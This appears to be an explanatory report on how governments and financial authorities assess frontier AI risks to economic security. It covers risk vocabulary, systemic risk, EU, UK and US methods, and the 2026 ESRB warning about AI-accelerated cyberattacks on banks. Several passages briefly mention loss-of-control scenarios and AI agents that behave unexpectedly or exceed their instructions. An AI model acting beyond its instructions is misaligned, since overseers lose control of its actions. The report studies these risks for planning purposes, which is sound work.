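# Assessing large-scale risks of frontier AI to economic security

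## What economic security means and what a risk assessment does

In an economic-security risk assessment of frontier AI, a public authority establishes whether the most capable AI models could seriously damage a national or regional economy, and decides what to do about it. The field is young and borrows most of its methods. Emergency planners contributed ways of ranking floods, power cuts and cyberattacks against one another, and financial authorities contributed ways of tracing how trouble at one bank spreads to the rest. The drawback is that the two professions use some of the same words differently, and recent AI laws have added other meanings.

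A frontier AI model is a general-purpose AI model at or near the highest level of capability at a given time. Unlike software built for one job, a general-purpose model can write computer code, summarise a contract and answer a bank's customers. Developers such as OpenAI and Anthropic train these models on very large amounts of data, and other companies then build products on them. Legislators often identify frontier models by the number of calculations used in training, but their thresholds differ. Schwab, Naidoo and colleagues (2026), in *Mapping General-Purpose AI Governance in Twenty AI Middle-Power Jurisdictions*, give the threshold in California's 2025 law as 10^26 operations. The EU AI Act presumes "high-impact capabilities" above 10^25, a tenth of that. Hacker, Edwards and Kasirzadeh (2026), in *AI, Digital Platforms, and the New Systemic Risk*, point out that advances in training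 methods and efficiency have already cast doubt on this approach.

For most economies, the exact threshold matters less than where the models come from. Companies in the United States and China build most of the leading models, as Schwab and colleagues observe, but the risks are global. Governments elsewhere must therefore cope with technology whose makers they can neither license nor tax. Because every product built on a model inherits the capabilities it gained in training, a single flaw could surface in banks, hospitals and ministries on the same day.

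### Two senses of economic security

Trade, foreign and security ministries use "economic security" for something that belongs to the state: secure supplies, working infrastructure, control over important technology, and freedom from economic pressure by other countries. The European Commission's *Strengthening EU economic security* (2025) ties the term to threats that arise from the EU's economic relationships with the wider world. Two years earlier the European Commission had proposed to assess four kinds of risk:

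- risks to supply chains, including energy
- risks to the physical and cyber security of critical infrastructure
- risks of losing sensitive technology to others
- risks that another state turns an economic dependency into a weapon

The last of these covers a government that threatens to cut off something its neighbour cannot do without. Japan appointed a minister for economic security in 2021 and passed an economic security law in 2022. Britain's prime minister wrote in the foreword to the 2025 National Security Strategy that "economic security is national security". The House of Commons Business and Trade Committee's *Toward A New Doctrine For Economic Security* examines whether the country's defences are fit for that purpose.

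Welfare and employment agencies use "economic security" to mean a household's ability to count on a job, an income or other resources that will support its standard of living now and in the foreseeable future. Arizona uses the term this way in the name of its Department of Economic Security, which the state legislature formed in 1972 by bringing together the state's employment and public welfare agencies.

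Frontier AI affects both senses of economic security, and it can push them in opposite directions. If a country's firms adopt a domestic model and find they can do without half their clerical staff, many households lose their income. But output holds up and no foreign government gains leverage, so a trade ministry might well record an improvement. If a foreign government instead orders a developer to stop serving that country, the state's economic security suffers immediately, but hardly anyone loses a job unless the ban lasts. Some legislators already want both kinds of harm examined together. In Biometric Update's *Bill before Congress would push federal oversight into frontier AI*, Senator Richard Blumenthal describes a US bill under which a federal body would examine AI models for threats to both infrastructure and labour markets.

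Economic security can be defined broadly as an economy's ability to keep supplying essential goods, services, payments and incomes despite shocks, attacks or pressure from other states. An authority that uses this definition has to gather evidence on wages as well as suppliers. It may have good reasons to use a narrower definition, such as a limited legal mandate, but it needs to state that choice at the start. Otherwise, readers may take a finding of low risk to supply chains to mean that jobs are safe too, even though the assessment didn't study them.

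### The vocabulary of risk

Disaster planners have long divided risk into parts, and the same division works well for AI. The *Global Assessment Report on Disaster Risk Reduction 2015*, from the United Nations office for disaster risk (UNISDR), treats risk as a function of hazard, exposure and vulnerability, and normally expresses it as the probability of a loss within a given period. The following example uses invented numbers to show what each term does.

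Shoppers in a certain country spend €400 million a day by card. The companies that process these payments rent computers from cloud providers, and one provider's data centres stop working for a day.

The *hazard* is the outage. PreventionWeb's *Understanding disaster risk* defines a hazard as a process, phenomenon or human activity that may cause harm, so a faulty software update and a deliberate attack both qualify. *Exposure* means the people, firms, functions or output that the hazard could reach. Here 60% of card payments run through the stricken provider, which puts €240 million of spending within reach. *Vulnerability* is how badly what is exposed would be hurt if the hazard reached it. Many shoppers have cash, or will come back tomorrow, so only a quarter of the exposed spending disappears for good. (A software vulnerability, meaning a flaw that an attacker can use, is a different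 thing.) *Severity*, which British planners call impact, is the size of the resulting harm:

€400 million × 0.60 × 0.25 = €60 million

*Likelihood* is the chance that the event happens within a stated period. If analysts put it at 10% over five years, the expected loss over those five years is 0.10 × €60 million, or €6 million.

The likelihood of an event depends on the period over which it is assessed. In the UK government's *A Guide to the 2026 National Risk Register* (2026), planners judge accidents and natural hazards over five years but malicious acts over two, because attackers' intentions and methods change faster. The likelihoods of an accidental outage and one caused by sabotage would therefore need adjustment before they could be compared.

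Separating the terms also shows how frontier AI could affect each one. The UK government notes that AI can automate the launch of cyberattacks and lower the barrier to entry. In the example, this would make an outage more likely without changing exposure or vulnerability. If all the payment companies began screening for fraud with the same AI model, the country would face a new hazard, the failure of that model, and would be heavily exposed to it. Card terminals that keep working offline would reduce vulnerability to both an outage and a model failure.

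However, this simple multiplication is less reliable for long or severe events. Suppose the outage lasts three days and the share of exposed spending that is lost rises from 25% on the first day to 40% on the second and 60% on the third, as people run out of cash. The daily losses are €60 million, €96 million and €144 million. They total €300 million, which is five times the one-day loss even though the outage lasts only three times as long. Averages can also obscure how severe the worst cases are. HM Treasury's *The Value of Resilience* cites KPMG modelling in which a small number of severe ransomware incidents account for a disproportionate share of financial firms' losses, and a one-in-a-hundred case costs a mid-sized firm more than £230 million. Planners therefore often use a reasonable worst-case scenario, which is the worst plausible version of an event, excluding highly unlikely extremes.

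Severity includes more than financial loss. A nationwide digital outage could stop communications, emergency services, transport and border control, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *Government Updates UK’s National Risk Register with Cyber Warnings*.

This vocabulary suits events with a beginning and an end better than it suits a slow decline in clerical employment, which doesn't happen on a particular date and so has no obvious likelihood. The UK government therefore separates acute risks, such as a flood or an attack, from chronic ones, which erode the economy or way of life over years. It classes the evolving impact of AI as chronic and assesses chronic risks by a separate method, though the officials responsible for each risk must also show how the chronic ones contribute to sudden emergencies. Many of frontier AI's possible effects on households are chronic, and an assessment designed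 only for emergencies would miss them.

### Four steps, and who takes them

Risk managers usually work in four steps: identification, analysis, evaluation and treatment.

Identification means listing the ways harm could occur. For card payments, the list might include an accidental outage, an attack, a foreign order to the cloud provider to suspend service, and a fraud-screening model that suddenly rejects valid payments. Oversights do the most damage at this step because anything left off the list is not estimated later.

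In the analysis, assessors estimate how likely and how severe each item is, as in the example above, and describe how uncertain those figures are. The UK government guards against groupthink by having panels from industry, local bodies, charities and universities challenge its estimates.

Evaluation compares the results with acceptance criteria, which are rules, fixed in advance, by which an authority judges whether an estimated risk is acceptable. A hypothetical rule might be that no event with more than a 1% chance of occurring in five years should be able to stop more than a quarter of card payments for a day. The outage above, at 10% and 60%, far exceeds both limits. Analysis depends mostly on evidence, whereas evaluation depends on how much harm a society will tolerate. Keeping them separate lets ministers debate the rule without reopening the estimate, and writing the rule down beforehand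 makes it harder for an authority to change it after seeing the estimate.

Treatment is what the authority then does about the risk. It can try to make the event rarer, move some payments to a second provider, help shops cope, or knowingly accept the risk. It then repeats the process, because a treatment can fail if, for example, the second provider turns out to rent its computers from the first.

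Three kinds of assessor carry out these steps, and each sees a different part of the problem. A developer assesses one model. It can test whether the model would help someone break into a cloud provider, but it has limited knowledge of where the model ends up or who relies on it. The criteria at this level concern the model itself. Under the proposed FRONTIER Act in the United States, for example, outside assessors would ask whether a model's anticipated benefits outweigh its catastrophic risk, according to *Frontier Act section by section* (2026), from Rep. Trahan's office. A supervisor assesses one firm, for instance whether a bank could keep serving its customers if its AI supplier went offline. A public body assesses a whole economy. The UK's National Risk Register is one such assessment, and the government added an entry for "digital resilience failure" to it after the global IT outage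 of July 2024.

All three can do their work well and still miss a shared dependency. Suppose a developer correctly finds that its fraud-screening model seldom fails, and the supervisors of twelve banks correctly find that each bank could manage for a day without it. Unless somebody checks which model each bank uses, nobody will know that all twelve use the same one. A commentary published by RUSI, a defence and security think tank in London, urges policymakers to look for such dependencies by mapping how essential services rely on cloud platforms, identity providers and security tools.

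### Systemic risk, and why sound firms are not enough

Financial authorities have the most developed account of how trouble spreads. In 2009, after the banking crisis, the G20 governments asked for guidance on which institutions and markets mattered to the whole system. Staff of the International Monetary Fund, the Bank for International Settlements (which serves the world's central banks) and the Financial Stability Board (which coordinates financial regulators) responded with *Guidance to Assess the Systemic Importance of Financial Institutions, Markets and Instruments* (2009). It defines systemic risk as a "risk of disruption to financial services" that is "caused by an impairment of all or parts of the financial system" and has "the potential to have serious negative consequences for the real economy", meaning production, trade and jobs outside finance.

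Both conditions exclude events that people loosely call systemic. A crash in share prices that makes households poorer and causes a recession is not systemic unless it also disrupts a financial service such as lending. A collapse in the value of AI companies would therefore be a serious economic event, but it would become systemic only if, for example, banks that had lent to them cut back credit to everybody else. Outside finance, "systemic risk" has a looser meaning: the risk that trouble in one part of a system spreads and impairs the whole. The EU AI Act gives the term a third meaning, tied to the capabilities of the most advanced models.

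The IMF, BIS and FSB judge how much an institution matters by its size, whether others could take over its work (substitutability) and its links to the rest of the system (interconnectedness). Size alone would miss some important firms, since a service that settles payments between banks may have no immediate replacement even if its balance sheet is small. The same criteria make sense for a cloud provider or an AI model. Importance is a matter of degree and changes with the state of the economy, and the three bodies warn that overly precise criteria would encourage firms to game them.

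The chapter *Systemic Risk and the Financial System* distinguishes a "domino" model of systemic risk, in which one failure causes another, as when a failed bank cannot repay its lenders, from a "tsunami" model, in which a shock hits everyone at once. Andrew Crockett, then general manager of the Bank for International Settlements, argued in *Marrying the micro- and macro-prudential dimensions of financial stability* (2000) that costly crises more often than not fit the tsunami model, arising because groups of institutions are exposed to the same risk factors. With AI, the shared factor may be a model, cloud service or piece of software on which many organisations rely, so that its failure affects them all together. Hacker and colleagues describe a single model underneath hundreds of applications as a point of failure of this kind.

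Checking firms one by one does not reveal the risk that they will all fail together. Suppose, again with invented numbers, that three companies process all of a country's card payments. Each uses a different cloud provider and has a 2% chance of a day-long outage in any year. If the outages are independent, the chance that all three companies have one in the same year is 0.02 × 0.02 × 0.02, or eight in a million, and the chance that all three happen on the same day is far smaller. The companies then all move to the same provider, which has only a 1% chance of such an outage. Each company has halved its own risk, but the country now has a 1% chance each year of losing all its card payments for a day. That is 1,250 times the earlier chance of all three having outages in the same year, let alone on the same day.

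Institutions can produce the same result by acting alike, even without a shared supplier. Crockett gives the example of a bank that prudently tightens its lending standards in a recession. If every bank does so, businesses that need credit fail, and the banks' existing loans become less likely to be repaid. Similarly, selling assets as prices fall protects the seller but pushes prices down further when everyone does it. Hacker and colleagues extend the point to AI, where institutions whose models share training data or design may react alike and make market swings larger.

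Crockett disagreed with the maxim that "financial stability is ensured as long as each and every institution is sound". For the reasons just given, he thought that sound individual firms were not enough to ensure stability. He also thought that keeping every firm sound was unnecessary, because the occasional failure of one firm is tolerable, and an authority that tries to prevent every failure will overprotect firms and weaken market discipline. He proposed a macroprudential view, which is concerned with the stability of the financial system as a whole.

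The two views can lead officials to opposite decisions on the same facts. The BIS's *Moving forward with macroprudential frameworks* (2018) describes how, in a lending boom, bank supervisors may see no need to tighten requirements because every bank looks solid, while the authority responsible for the whole system worries about the risk the banks are taking on together. In the payments example, the third company's supervisor would have good reason to approve its move to the more reliable provider, but an authority responsible for the country's payments would have good reason to object.

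## How governments assess national and economic-security risks

Several governments already run assessments that bear on AI, and an authority responsible for a whole economy can build on their methods, though governments designed each one for another purpose. The EU wanted to find technologies it could lose to rivals, British planners rank emergencies, a US law ordered a study of global catastrophes, and the US Commerce Department investigates imports. AI has a different role in each of the four, so a regulator who borrows one of these methods also inherits its gaps.

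### The EU: AI as a technology to protect

The European Commission and the EU's foreign policy chief adopted the European Economic Security Strategy in June 2023. It covers risks to supply chains, critical infrastructure and sensitive technology, as well as economic pressure from other states. VLAIO, the innovation agency of Flanders, summarises the strategy's three types of response as making the EU more competitive, protecting it against risks, and forming partnerships with other countries.

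In October 2023 the European Commission listed ten critical technology areas and picked four to assess first: advanced semiconductors, AI, quantum technologies and biotechnologies (*Commission recommends carrying out risk assessments on four critical technology areas*, 2023). It based the choice on how far a technology could transform other sectors, how readily civilian work on it could serve military ends, and whether someone could use it to violate human rights. The Commission considered these four "highly likely" to present the most sensitive and immediate risks, and recommended that member states assess them collectively by the end of 2023.

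National governments therefore assess the risks together with the Commission. They consult companies, and the guiding principles protect the confidentiality of what they learn, as European Sources Online notes. Together they reach a shared judgement of the level and nature of the risk. They can discuss measures only on the basis of that judgement, which the Commission committed not to prejudge. This separates analysis from treatment, as described earlier, but the separation is slightly less complete than it appears. The Commission had already shortlisted AI as highly likely to pose a risk, so a collective finding of low risk would have been awkward.

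The Commission has published mostly policy and little of what the assessments found, so companies can't check its measures against an estimate of the danger. In January 2024 it proposed tighter screening of foreign investment and issued white papers on export controls and on European investment abroad. A year later it asked member states to review their companies' investments outside the EU in semiconductors, AI and quantum technologies. In December 2025, *Strengthening EU economic security* set out a broader agenda covering strategic dependencies, sensitive data and critical infrastructure, and called for more active use of the EU's existing powers.

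The 2023 exercise also covered only one of the strategy's four risks, the security and leakage of technology. An analyst working on leakage asks who might acquire European AI know-how and why. That would not cover a Dutch hospital's dependence on an American model if the hospital would have to cancel operations when the developer withdrew it, or the risk to infrastructure from an AI-assisted attack on a power company. For an economy that buys most of its frontier models from abroad, both probably matter more to the supply of everyday services than leaked know-how does. The collective format is still worth copying, because governments that pool their evidence may notice a common dependency that none of them would find alone.

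### The UK: one scale for every emergency

The British method is much broader. The Cabinet Office, which coordinates the work of government, maintains a classified National Security Risk Assessment. The UK government's *National Risk Register 2026* (2026) is the public version, intended mainly for emergency planners, businesses and voluntary groups. It lists 87 standalone risks and 8 linked scenarios, and leaves out some highly sensitive subjects.

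A lead department is responsible for each risk. Its officials write a reasonable worst-case scenario, estimate the likelihood, score the impact, and submit the result to outside panels. According to the UK government, a risk enters the public register only if it would substantially affect the country's safety, security or critical systems at a national level.

A worst-case scenario has to be specific enough to plan against. For river flooding, it is a two-week event in a large urban area that cuts off electricity and telecommunications for several weeks. For a pandemic caused by an unknown pathogen, half the population falls ill. Planners use these scenarios as plausible worst cases rather than forecasts, on the assumption that an organisation ready for them can also handle milder events. They still have to decide how severe a scenario can be before it stops being plausible. Flood planners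 can consult long records of river levels, but anyone writing a scenario about a failing AI model would have only a few years of experience to draw on, much of it with models that are now obsolete.

Officials score the scenario's harm from 0 to 5 on each of seven dimensions: human welfare, essential services, the economy, public behaviour, security, international order and the environment. They consider scope, scale and duration, and focus on harm within the UK even when the event happens abroad. They then combine the seven scores into one. The table takes its likelihood bands from the UK government's guide to the 2026 register, and its indicators of cost and deaths from the government's *Risk assessment methodology*, which dates from the 2023 edition. Likelihood and impact are scored separately, so a risk can score 2 for likelihood and 5 for impact.

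| Score | Likelihood | Impact | Economic cost | Deaths |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Below 0.2% | Minor | Millions of pounds | 1–8 |
| 2 | 0.2–1% | Limited | Tens of millions | 9–40 |
| 3 | 1–5% | Moderate | Hundreds of millions | 41–200 |
| 4 | 5–25% | Significant | Billions | 201–1,000 |
| 5 | Above 25% | Catastrophic | Tens of billions | Over 1,000 |

Each step up the likelihood scale multiplies the probability by about five, and each step up the cost scale multiplies the loss by about ten. This lets planners fit a burst water main and a pandemic on one chart, but it makes the chart coarse. For example, two hypothetical risks could both score 4 for likelihood and 4 for impact. One has a 5% chance of costing £1 billion, an expected loss of £50 million. The other has a 25% chance of costing £9 billion, an expected loss of £2.25 billion. They share a square on the chart, although the second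 expected loss is 45 times the first. The top cost band also has no upper limit, so losses of £20 billion and £400 billion get the same score.

The 2026 edition places "digital resilience failure", the entry inspired by the global IT outage of 2024, in that square. Infosecurity Magazine reports an uncertainty range of 1% to over 25% for its likelihood and moderate to catastrophic for its impact, or from hundreds of millions to tens of billions of pounds. A sophisticated cyberattack on data centres has the same central likelihood but only a moderate impact.

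None of the additions that the government describes in its guide is an emergency specific to AI. Officials treat AI as a chronic risk that also worsens other risks, particularly cyberattacks. In February 2026 an MP asked whether the next register would include loss-of-control scenarios, in which people can no longer direct or stop an AI system. Jarvis (2026), the Cabinet Office minister, replied in *Artificial Intelligence* that the existing register already referred to AI as a chronic risk. The government also keeps a separate AI risk register, which includes loss of control.

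In October the minister for AI spoke more urgently, telling Parliament that Britain must prepare for serious incidents in which AI agents (systems that carry out tasks on their own) behave unexpectedly or exceed their instructions (Narayan, 2026, *Artificial Intelligence Policy*). The minister said the government would set up a specialist team to respond to them. Such a team would seem to need acute scenarios for planning, and the Centre for Long-Term Resilience, a British think tank, had already urged the government to add some to the public register.

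An Australian exercise shows what those entries might contain. In The Strategist's *AI's national‑security risks are falling through the gaps* (2025), the organisers describe how 64 specialists applied the British method to five AI threats. The specialists estimated a 10–20% chance that losing control of an AI system would cause at least moderate harm to Australia within five years. They thought it 40–50% likely that AI would cause such harm by giving more people dangerous capabilities, such as the ability to mount advanced cyberattacks or build biological weapons. If that happened, they expected 201 to 1,000 deaths or $2 billion to $20 billion in economic damage a year.

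The organisers conclude that all five threats exceed traditional dangers such as a terrorist attack on public transport. However, British officials assess malicious risks over two years, while the Australian figures cover five. If the danger is constant over time, a 40–50% chance over five years is about 18–24% over two, which moves it from the highest British likelihood band to the next. That is still a high score, but the figures are specialists' judgements about events with little precedent, so they are too imprecise for close comparison with risks that have a long record.

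### The critics of the British method

Much of the criticism concerns pandemics. In the 2017 register, the government estimated that an emerging infectious disease could cause up to 100 deaths. Researchers at Cambridge and Oxford later told Parliament that this was a gross underestimate even given the evidence at the time, and that it had left pandemic plans too focused on influenza, whereas Covid-19 is caused by a coronavirus.

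The Cabinet Office asked the Royal Academy of Engineering to review its method for assessing national risks, and in 2021 the academy set out seven principles for improving it. The academy wanted decisions to depend more on impact and preparedness than on likelihood, and wanted assessors to explore how risks affect one another. In December 2021 the House of Lords committee on risk assessment and risk planning went further and called the system "deficient" and too inflexible. It also called the secrecy around the classified assessment "unacceptable and unnecessary".

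Relying on single scenarios is probably the most serious problem when governments assess risks from AI. Suppose planners write one scenario in which a widely used model goes offline for a day, and banks respond by keeping enough staff to process urgent payments by hand. If the model instead stays online and makes subtle errors for two weeks before anybody notices, the extra staff are little help, because the banks need reliable records and a way to reverse thousands of transactions. The two failures differ in kind, so preparing for the worst case of one doesn't prepare banks for the other.

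Critics also objected to the government's former practice of assessing every risk over two years. That period suits a terrorist plot but is too short to reveal a dependence on a few suppliers that builds up over a decade. Scoring risks one at a time also misses how they combine. The government's guide to the 2026 register cites the 2025 voltage surge that cut power across Spain and Portugal, and describes how a national power failure in Britain could quickly cause water, communications and transport to fail too.

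The government has changed a good deal in response. It now assesses accidents and natural hazards over five years, although malicious risks are still assessed over two. Since 2023 the register's entries have described variations on the main scenario, and the eight linked scenarios in the 2026 edition partly show how risks combine. The guide also advises infrastructure operators to consider whether their plans would work if power and water failed together. The UK government's *Chronic risks analysis*, first published in July 2025, covers 26 slower risks, including AI use and capability, reliance on global supply chains, and the concentration of risk in dominant technology companies. Its analysts look at how these risks might develop and interact instead of giving each a probability.

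The UK government (2026) explains in a progress report on resilience that officials update their risk assessments continuously. Parliament gets an annual resilience statement, which a minister delivered alongside the new register in July, according to Defence Online (2026). The government agreed with the Lords on the principle of openness but declined to publish the classified assessment in full.

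Some of the remaining complaints directly concern economic security. In 2025 the National Preparedness Commission, an independent body, found the register's assessments "still too vague to compel action" and its method for combining risks unclear. It preferred Finland's national assessment, which shows how badly each risk could damage each of the country's vital functions. In April 2026 four MPs from different parties argued that a foreign state could use its legal powers to make a technology company cut off or interfere with services in Britain, and that the register failed to treat this as an acute risk. An AI model hosted abroad is an obvious candidate for such an order.

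### The US: catastrophes without probabilities

In the United States, the Global Catastrophic Risk Management Act of 2022 requires the secretary of homeland security and the head of the Federal Emergency Management Agency to coordinate an assessment of global catastrophic and existential risks over the next 30 years. The assessment covers AI, asteroids and comets, climate change, nuclear war, pandemics and supervolcanoes. Officials commissioned it from RAND, a research organisation. *Global Catastrophic Risk Assessment* (Willis, Narayanan and colleagues, 2024) reviews unclassified research on each hazard. The act also requires officials to write a strategy to protect the civilian population and test it in a national exercise.

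For each of the six risks, the RAND team asked how the event could unfold, what harm would follow, how good the evidence is, whether the risk will change in the next decade, and what anyone could do about it. Harm could be deaths, damage to ecosystems, societal instability or reduced human capability. The team counted economic losses as societal instability and proposed to describe them by their intensity, geographic extent and duration, without setting monetary bands like the British ones.

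Willis and colleagues gave figures for natural hazards that have a record of past events. An asteroid about 30 metres across, big enough to devastate a city, reaches Earth roughly once a century, and a supervolcano erupts about once every 15,000 years. They gave no probability of their own for AI. They found little empirical evidence on either the likelihood or the consequences of the risk, and little rigorous modelling to use instead. They called the risk "deeply uncertain", by which they mean that analysts don't know, or can't agree on, which model of events to use, what probabilities to put into it, or how to value the outcomes.

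The RAND team reported surveys of machine-learning researchers as evidence of what researchers think. In 2022, the median answer among 559 researchers was a 5% probability that the long-run effect of advanced AI would be "extremely bad", for instance human extinction. Surveys in 2016 and 2019 had produced figures of 5% and 2%. The team doubted that even expert elicitation, a structured way of turning specialists' judgements into probabilities, would produce estimates that deserve much confidence for such a new risk. It also worried that ranking six very different hazards by probability would "submerge more information than it would reveal".

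Analysts can study a risk without estimating how likely it is by using what is sometimes called a storyline. They trace the chain of events from cause to harm, mark the links they understand poorly, and look for places to break the chain. For AI, the chain starts either with a malicious person using a model to do damage or with a model going wrong inside a system people rely on. In one example, attackers send households fake discount offers that shift their electricity use into the hours of peak demand, the grid fails, and hospitals lose power. Verifying the messages or giving hospitals backup generators could break this chain.

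The economic evidence was thin. Willis and colleagues cite the trading firm Knight Capital, which lost $440 million in one day in 2012 because of a fault in new high-speed trading software. The case shows how fast automated errors can cost money, but the software was not a frontier AI model. Their more useful conclusion is that whether a disruption becomes a catastrophe will depend more on the weaknesses and connections of economic and social systems than on any revolutionary capability of AI. An assessor who accepts this would spend at least as much time on exposure and vulnerability as on the models themselves.

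The study is less convincing on recovery. The RAND team judged planning for response and recovery "not applicable" to AI because nobody knows how a catastrophe would unfold. British planners face the same uncertainty about many risks, so they prepare for consequences that different events share, such as the loss of an essential service. A country can stockpile cash or rehearse manual payments without knowing whether a cyberattack, a software update or a misbehaving AI agent will make them necessary.

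Parts of the assessment are also dated. In 2024 the team saw no compelling evidence that AI could take control from humans within 30 years, and regarded such scenarios as thought exercises. Two years later, Narayan was preparing for AI agents that act beyond their instructions. Such incidents are far from a takeover, but they have made loss of control over AI part of ordinary emergency planning. A later RAND paper, *Legal and Policy Approaches to Mitigate Catastrophic Harms from AI* (Romanosky, Treyger and Alhajjar, 2026), draws on consultations with 24 US experts to identify the most promising ways to make an AI catastrophe less likely.

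### Investigations that lead to trade measures

The US Commerce Department uses a method with much more immediate consequences. Under Section 232 of the Trade Expansion Act of 1962, it investigates whether imports of a product "threaten to impair" national security. Another department or an affected company can request an investigation, or the commerce secretary can open one without a request. The secretary consults the Defense Department and has 270 days to report. If the secretary finds a threat, the president has 90 days to decide whether to agree and what to do, and normally another 15 days to carry out the decision.

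Investigators under Section 232 consider how much domestic production national defence requires and whether the country's industry can supply it, but they don't have to estimate a probability or a loss. They must also consider how foreign competition affects the welfare of domestic industries, including unemployment and the loss of skills, so the law touches on both senses of economic security. These broad factors give the government a lot of discretion. In 2018 President Trump used Section 232 to impose tariffs of 25% on steel and 10% on aluminium. The Commerce Department opened an investigation into semiconductors in April 2025, and in January 2026 the president imposed a 25% tariff on a narrow group of advanced AI chips.

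Supply-chain reviews trace where materials and components come from, identify where one supplier or country could hold up production, and recommend remedies, which need not include trade measures. In 2021 President Biden ordered departments to study four supply chains within 100 days, and the Commerce Department reviewed semiconductors. The department can also use the Defense Production Act to compel companies to answer its surveys. A similar power would help an authority find out which AI models its banks and hospitals depend on, because companies may have commercial reasons not to disclose their suppliers.

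Section 232 is faster than the EU's procedure and gives the assessment a definite result. The drawback is that one administration can open the investigation, conduct it and act on it without persuading 27 governments or publishing acceptance criteria beforehand. Section 232 also suits chips better than models, because customs officers can tax chips at the border, while customers usually reach models over the internet. If a country without a frontier developer found a way to tax foreign models, its own firms would pay more for them and still have no domestic model to switch to.

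## How financial authorities assessed frontier AI as a systemic risk

Emergency planners and trade ministries have mostly treated AI as one item on a longer list. In June 2026 a financial authority, the European Systemic Risk Board (ESRB), assessed it separately, as a threat to a whole financial system. The ESRB has been responsible for macroprudential oversight in the EU since the years after the banking crisis, but it does not supervise banks itself. It brings together the European Central Bank (ECB), national central banks, European and national supervisors, the European Commission and independent experts, so many of the bodies that would have to act on its findings also help reach them.

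The ESRB's General Board, which reviews the main risks every quarter, rated systemic cyber risk "elevated" in March 2026 and "severe" in June, according to the ESRB press release *Frontier AI models could strain cyber resilience in the financial system* (2026). On 25 June the Board adopted a formal warning, *Warning of the European Systemic Risk Board* (2026). The ESRB published the warning on 7 July and set out the analysis behind it in *Addressing frontier AI models with cyber capabilities from a financial stability perspective* (2026).

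The ESRB defines a frontier AI model as an advanced general-purpose model that can materially affect cyberattacks or the defence against them. This definition is narrower than usual and limits the assessment to harm from cyberattacks. The assessment would not cover even large losses from bad loans that banks made because the same AI model misjudged their borrowers.

### How faster attacks could disable many institutions at once

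The ESRB's argument begins with software flaws. Finding a serious one used to take skilled specialists a lot of work, so such discoveries were fairly rare. A researcher who found one would normally tell the software's maker privately and wait, usually 90 days, before publishing it, which gave the maker time to fix it with a patch. The ESRB expects frontier models to find many more flaws, some of them in software that experts had considered fully secure, and to combine several minor flaws into a serious one.

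To use a flaw, an attacker needs an exploit, a tool or technique for breaking in through it. Human experts took days or weeks to write one, but the ESRB estimates that a frontier model takes minutes or hours. Patches can even help the attacker, because a model can use what a patch changes to find the original flaw and attack organisations that haven't installed the patch yet.

Banks can't safely install every patch on the day it arrives, because a faulty one can bring down a payment system. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a bank needs five days to test and install a patch. If attackers take 14 days to turn the patch into an exploit, the bank has nine days to spare. If they take 12 hours, it is open to attack for four and a half days. The bank could cut its testing to a few hours, but it would then be more likely to cause an outage itself.

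A larger number of flaws adds to the problem. Banks rank flaws by severity and how likely attackers are to use them, and deal with the worst first. If a bank can handle 20 critical patches a month and 15 arrive, it keeps up. If 60 arrive, it falls behind by 40 a month and has 120 outstanding after three months. Ranking is then much less useful, because everything near the top of the list is urgent. Minor flaws wait even longer, which gives attackers more of them to combine.

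These difficulties may not stay confined to individual banks, because banks run much of the same software, rent computers from a few cloud providers, and rely on the same open-source components (software that anyone may use and modify). A flaw in one of these shared dependencies could let attackers into many institutions at once. EU law requires most financial firms to keep a register of their contracts with technology suppliers, but the ESRB cautions that the registers may omit suppliers further down the chain and that some firms are exempt.

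Institutions could also fail together by coincidence, without any common dependency or coordinated attack. The ESRB points out that financial stability has relied on successful attacks being rare and seldom overlapping. As a hypothetical example, if each of 30 institutions were out of action for one day a year, at random and independently, two or more would be down together on about one day a year. If each were out of action for ten days a year, two or more would be down together on about 72 days.

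The ESRB worries most about payment systems and about clearing and settlement, the processes that complete trades in shares and other assets. Few of these systems have a ready substitute. If they stopped, or if smaller disruptions recurred, customers might lose confidence and move their money elsewhere, including abroad. This could also strain banks that were not attacked.

### Why the ESRB expects attackers to benefit first

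The ESRB groups the resulting weaknesses into four areas:

- time, because firms must patch complex systems quickly without breaking them
- the ability of defenders to test their systems, and to detect and respond to attacks
- concentration, meaning reliance on a few AI providers, cloud providers and widely used pieces of software
- the ability of authorities to keep their expectations, stress tests and emergency preparations up to date

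It also describes three asymmetries. One is between the EU and the countries where developers build the leading models. Anthropic and OpenAI at first gave access to their strongest cyber models mainly to American institutions. They later gave access to some EU institutions, though not in every member state, and Anthropic then withdrew access to its latest models, citing US export controls. When the ESRB was writing in mid-2026, European banks therefore faced the prospect of being attacked with tools they couldn't use to check their own systems.

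Small institutions are also at a disadvantage to large ones. Licences for defensive tools, specialist staff and dealings with regulators cost a small bank nearly as much as a large one, so they take up a larger share of its budget. The ESRB adds that the weakest institution may affect the stability of the rest.

The asymmetry between attackers and defenders matters most to the argument. Frontier models make attacks cheaper, so more people can attempt them. Defenders can use the same models to find and repair flaws, and the ESRB believes that in the long run this will probably outweigh the help to attackers. But it expects the benefits to arrive gradually over the next few years. Banks have to keep their services running, test each change, wait for suppliers to write patches, and maintain old systems whose designers gave little thought to security. Regulators' own requirements for testing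 and documentation add to the delay.

There is a reasonable case that defenders will benefit before attackers. Developers were releasing their strongest cyber models to selected defenders before the public, so defenders might repair the worst flaws before criminals obtained anything comparable. The ESRB would answer that access was uneven, that repairing a flaw takes longer than finding one, and that attackers will eventually get such models through leaks, theft, open release or their own development. This is plausible, but the ESRB doesn't estimate how long either side will need. For example, defenders would benefit first if criminals needed two years to get a comparable model and banks could repair most of the important flaws within one year.

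### What the assessment rests on, and what it lacks

The clearest evidence comes from the UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests advanced models. Its test is a simulated 32-step attack on a company network, from reconnaissance to complete control, that would take a human an estimated 20 hours. Models released at the end of 2025 completed 34% of the steps on average. Within months, the newest models could complete all 32 on the same budget. Anthropic's Claude Mythos was the first model the institute had tested to do so, according to Digital Watch's *Claude Mythos AI model triggers global cyber risk review*.

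This is good evidence that the models improved quickly, and it doesn't depend on the developers' own tests. It is weaker evidence about banks. A simulated company may be easier to break into than a large bank whose security staff are watching for intruders, and success against one network doesn't show that an attacker could stop a country's payments. The ESRB acknowledges that data on real-world use of the models are limited, and it often writes that they can "reportedly" do something. Its data end on 1 June 2026, so any authority using the assessment now would need to update it.

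The ESRB doesn't estimate how likely an AI-assisted attack is to cause a systemic crisis or how large the losses would be. Its rating of "severe" doesn't correspond to a range of probability or cost, unlike the scores on Britain's National Risk Register. The only cost given in the analytical report is for the global IT outage of July 2024. A faulty update from the security company CrowdStrike caused the outage, which cost the Fortune 500, the largest US companies by revenue, an estimated $5 billion or more. The case shows how much damage a bad patch can do, but it didn't involve an attacker or an AI model, and the figure covers companies in every industry.

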